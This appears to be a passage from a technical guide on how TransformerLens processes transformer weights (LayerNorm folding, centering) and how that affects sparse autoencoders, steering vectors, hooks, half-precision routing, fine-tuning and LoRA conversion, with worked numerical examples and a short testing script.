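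Either default can mislead someone who doesn't know which one applies. Under the old default, people who studied weights got the right matrices automatically, but people who exchanged activations with other software could get mismatches. The new default avoids those mismatches, but people who study weights can now get unfolded matrices without realizing it. The old default caused fewer problems for RMSNorm models, which include most recent ones, because folding leaves their stream vectors unchanged. A library could serve both groups by keeping the running model raw and calculating P diag(γ)W whenever a user asks for the effective weights.

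### Dictionaries and steering vectors from the other setting

A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary of activation directions. It encodes an activation vector as a small number of active features and reconstructs the vector from them. Researchers train these dictionaries on a model's activations, then publish the dictionaries for others to use. Problems arise if a user records activations in a different setting from the one used for training.

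For a dictionary trained on the residual stream, only the centering of writing weights matters, since it removes the mean from every stream vector of a LayerNorm model. Suppose a feature has encoder weights (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and bias −3, and is active when its input plus the bias is positive. For x = (3, 1, −1, 1), the input is 4 and the sum is 4 − 3 = 1, so the feature is on. For the centered vector (2, 0, −2, 0), the input is 2 and the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the feature is off. Centering lowers a feature's input by the mean of x times the sum of its encoder weights. Typically, the symptom is that a dictionary reported as good reconstructs poorly.

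If the dictionary was trained on centered vectors, a user of the raw model can easily fix the mismatch by subtracting the mean from each stream vector before encoding it. A dictionary trained on raw vectors needs the raw model, because the processed stream no longer contains the mean. If a few activation vectors each have a mean of zero, up to rounding, they came from a model with centered writing weights.

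For dictionaries trained on a head's averaged values, the two settings differ by the constant b_V + βW_V, which default processing moves into the layer's output bias. Subtracting this constant from the raw values gives the processed ones. Unlike the mean of the stream, the constant is the same for every token.

SAELens, a widely used library for training these dictionaries, records the setting in its training configuration. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the entry `model_from_pretrained_kwargs` holds the options passed to TransformerLens' old loader. The guide also says it is often best to set `center_writing_weights` to false, which keeps the stream vectors the same as Hugging Face's. Dictionaries published through SAELens include all their training settings in `cfg.json`, so users can look up this entry. If it is empty, they have to know which defaults applied at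 the time, and the 2026 change makes those harder to guess.

SAELens can also train on raw activations from a model loaded directly from Hugging Face. The finished dictionaries are ordinary PyTorch modules, advertised as working with any framework. Because they accept any vector of the right length, a mismatch in centering will not raise an error.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change the model's behavior (for example, to make its answers more polite), are less sensitive. Every later LayerNorm removes the mean, so adding v or vP has the same effect. But researchers often scale a steering vector to length 1 and then multiply it by a chosen strength. The vector (3, 1, −1, 1) has length 3.46, and the part left after LayerNorm removes the mean has length 2.83. Scaling the vector to length 1 reduces the length of that part to 0.82, so the same strength has a weaker effect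 than with the centered vector. Centering v before scaling it removes the difference.

Removing a direction from the stream, instead of adding one, can give different results for the raw and processed vectors, even when the direction is the same. For example, suppose an analyst removes the first coordinate direction, (1, 0, 0, 0). The raw vector (3, 1, −1, 1) becomes (0, 1, −1, 1), which LayerNorm centers to (−0.25, 0.75, −1.25, 0.75). The processed vector (2, 0, −2, 0) becomes (0, 0, −2, 0), which LayerNorm centers to (0.5, 0.5, −1.5, 0.5). The two results agree if the analyst centers the direction first, because the amount removed then doesn't depend on the mean of x.

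### What a hook after the norm returns

A folded normalization layer in TransformerLens only centers its input and divides it by the standard deviation, so a hook on its output returns a different vector than a hook on the raw layer's output. In the example with x = (3, 1, −1, 1), the raw layer returns (2.928, 0, −0.707, −0.1) and the folded layer returns (1.414, 0, −1.414, 0).

Multiplying a saved vector from one setting by weights from the other gives the wrong neuron input. The correct weight term is 3.536, but the folded vector times the raw column (1, 2, −1, 0) gives 2.828, and the raw vector times the folded column (2, 2, −0.5, 0) gives 6.209. The same error affects dictionaries and linear classifiers trained on the input to an MLP. A folded LayerNorm always returns a vector with mean zero and length √d, so one output is enough to tell which setting produced it.

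Changes in the hooks can cause similar confusion. In compatibility mode, `hook_attn_in`, `hook_mlp_in` and `hook_q_input` record the stream before the norm, as in the old library. TransformerLens documents two exceptions under issue 1317 of its tracker. In models that normalize after their components, such as OLMo 2 and BERT, these hooks record the stream after attention. DeepSeek's models, which compress keys and values into a shared vector, have no separate query, key and value hooks. Code that compares "the input to attention" across model families can therefore compare different quantities under one name, with or without folding.

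### Half precision and mixtures of experts

Folding multiplies each weight by a gain and rounds the product to the model's number format. Rounding to 16-bit floating point (float16) changes a weight by up to about 0.05%, and rounding to bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits, changes it by up to about 0.4%. The new TransformerLens loader does the arithmetic in 32 bits so that errors don't accumulate over several steps, but the final rounding remains if the result goes back into a 16-bit model.

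Such errors are normally small, but a mixture-of-experts model can amplify them. Each layer of such a model has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. Suppose the router picks two experts, and the second- and third-ranked scores are 1.4003 and 1.4001. An error of 0.0003 can swap their order, so that a different expert processes the token and the output changes abruptly.

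TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports tests of this effect on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. In half precision, the absolute error in the logits compared with the default model had a standard deviation of around 0.002. The maintainers suggest skipping weight processing or using a more precise number format.

The figure is weaker evidence against folding than its place in the documentation suggests. TransformerLens skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, and it skips centering the writing weights because Mixtral uses RMSNorm. The remaining default steps are centering the unembedding, which happens after all the routing, and processing the value biases, which Mixtral doesn't have. If TransformerLens already skipped those steps when the maintainers ran the test, the processing couldn't have sent a token to a different expert, and the routing errors would have come from something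 else, such as the order of operations in the old loader's reimplementation. More precision would help whatever the source, but skipping the processing would help only if it caused the errors.

Two correct implementations can differ slightly even without any processing. The new loader uses the plain version of attention, called "eager", because hooks can't record attention scores inside the faster version that Hugging Face uses by default. According to TransformerLens, the two versions differ by about 0.001 even in 32-bit arithmetic. Loading the Hugging Face model with the eager setting as well removes this source of difference when comparing the libraries.

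### An ε that the loader replaced

In 2024, a version of GPT-2 small appeared that worked without LayerNorm, after fine-tuning that replaced the scales with constants one layer at a time. Its author wanted people to be able to load it with Hugging Face's standard GPT-2 code, which always applies a LayerNorm. He therefore kept the layers and made them harmless by setting ε to 10¹² and the gains before attention and the MLPs to 10⁶. The scale is then

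√(2 + 10¹²) ≈ 10⁶

for a stream vector with variance 2, and practically the same for any other. Multiplying by the gain cancels it, so the layer returns the centered vector unchanged. The remaining subtraction of the mean has no effect, because the author had already centered the reading weights.

The old TransformerLens loader replaced ε with its own value. With an ordinary ε such as 10⁻⁵, the layer divides by the true scale again and then multiplies by a million, so the vector (3, 1, −1, 1) becomes about (1.4 million, 0, −1.4 million, 0) instead of (2, 0, −2, 0). Folding would have moved the factor of a million into the reading weights, where it is harder to recognize as part of a trick with ε.

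One user's workaround was to load the model with folding off and set ε back to 10¹² in every norm. Another option is to divide these gains by a million, fold, and replace every norm with a layer that does nothing. The user then also has to record in the model's configuration that it has no normalization, because otherwise the library's logit attribution function still normalizes each component's output.

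This error was obvious because the values were extreme. A loader that used 10⁻⁵ where the checkpoint had 10⁻⁶ would change the scale of this vector by about two parts in a million, too little for anyone to notice. With raw weights, the new loader should avoid the problem because it runs Hugging Face's own normalization layers.

### Training a folded model

Folded weights compute the same function as raw ones, but they learn differently. Leave out β, hold the gain fixed, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the effective weights W_eff = diag(γ)W. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the raw matrix is diag(γ)G. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η on the raw matrix then changes the effective weights to

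diag(γ)(W − η diag(γ)G) = W_eff − η diag(γ²)G

while a step on the folded matrix gives W_eff − ηG. The raw model therefore multiplies the learning rate for row i by γ_i². With the gain (2, 1, 0.5, 1), the first stream coordinate learns 16 times as fast as the third in the raw model, and at the same rate in the folded one. (In a LayerNorm model, one can center both results without changing the function.)

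For the neuron with normalized input (1.414, 0, −1.414, 0), suppose the loss falls by one unit for every unit the neuron's input rises. With η = 0.1, one step on the folded weights raises the input by 0.4. A step on the raw weights raises it by 0.85, of which 0.8 comes from the first coordinate.

Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each gradient, so its first step moves every raw weight by about η regardless of the gradient's size. The effective weights in row i then move by η|γ_i|, so the factor is |γ_i| instead of γ_i². Updating a trainable γ_i also rescales row i of every matrix that reads from the norm, including W_Q, W_K and W_V in all heads of the layer. A folded model has no parameter that does this. The bias β also links parameters, because changing W changes the effective bias b + βW. In GPT-2, folding separates the embedding from the unembedding, so they can diverge during training.

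A training run on folded weights with the usual learning rate can therefore give a different loss curve and final model, even when the code has no bug. Anyone reproducing a published fine-tuning result should train the raw model and fold afterwards. The folded model can still be trained, because it can represent the same functions.

Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes W and trains a small correction AB, where A has d rows and only a few columns. A LoRA file made for the raw model has to be converted before it is used with the folded one. For a reading matrix, this means multiplying row i of A by γ_i, which turns the correction into diag(γ)AB, and adding βAB to the effective bias. If the file is loaded unchanged, the model still runs, but the correction is wrong wherever the gain differs from 1.

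### Testing the result

To check a processed model, one should compare its log-probabilities, not its logits, with the original model's, because vocabulary centering shifts the logits.

With the new loader, the check takes a few lines, because the same object holds the raw model first and the processed model afterwards:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

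model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
tokens = model.to_tokens(text)
with torch.no_grad():
    before = model(tokens).log_softmax(dim=-1)
    model.enable_compatibility_mode()
    after = model(tokens).log_softmax(dim=-1)
print((before - after).abs().max())
```

`text` should be a few hundred words of ordinary prose, and the model should already be trained, because several mistakes don't show up when all the gains are 1. The relevant measure is the largest difference over all tokens and positions. The folded Gemma 4 checkpoint stayed within 0.001 of the original in 32-bit arithmetic, so a much larger difference needs an explanation.

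You can find the cause by reloading the model and turning on one step at a time with the switches of `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens's own tests use a similar method, running GPT-2 with raw weights, with only the old hook names, and with full processing. If the model gives wrong results with only the old hook names, the fault lies outside the weight processing.

Comparing against a separately loaded Hugging Face model also tests the loader, but both models must use the same number format, eager attention and identical tokens. A token mismatch is easy to miss because TransformerLens by default puts a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of a text, even for models that were not trained with one there. If the other library omits it, every position shifts by one and the two models look completely different.
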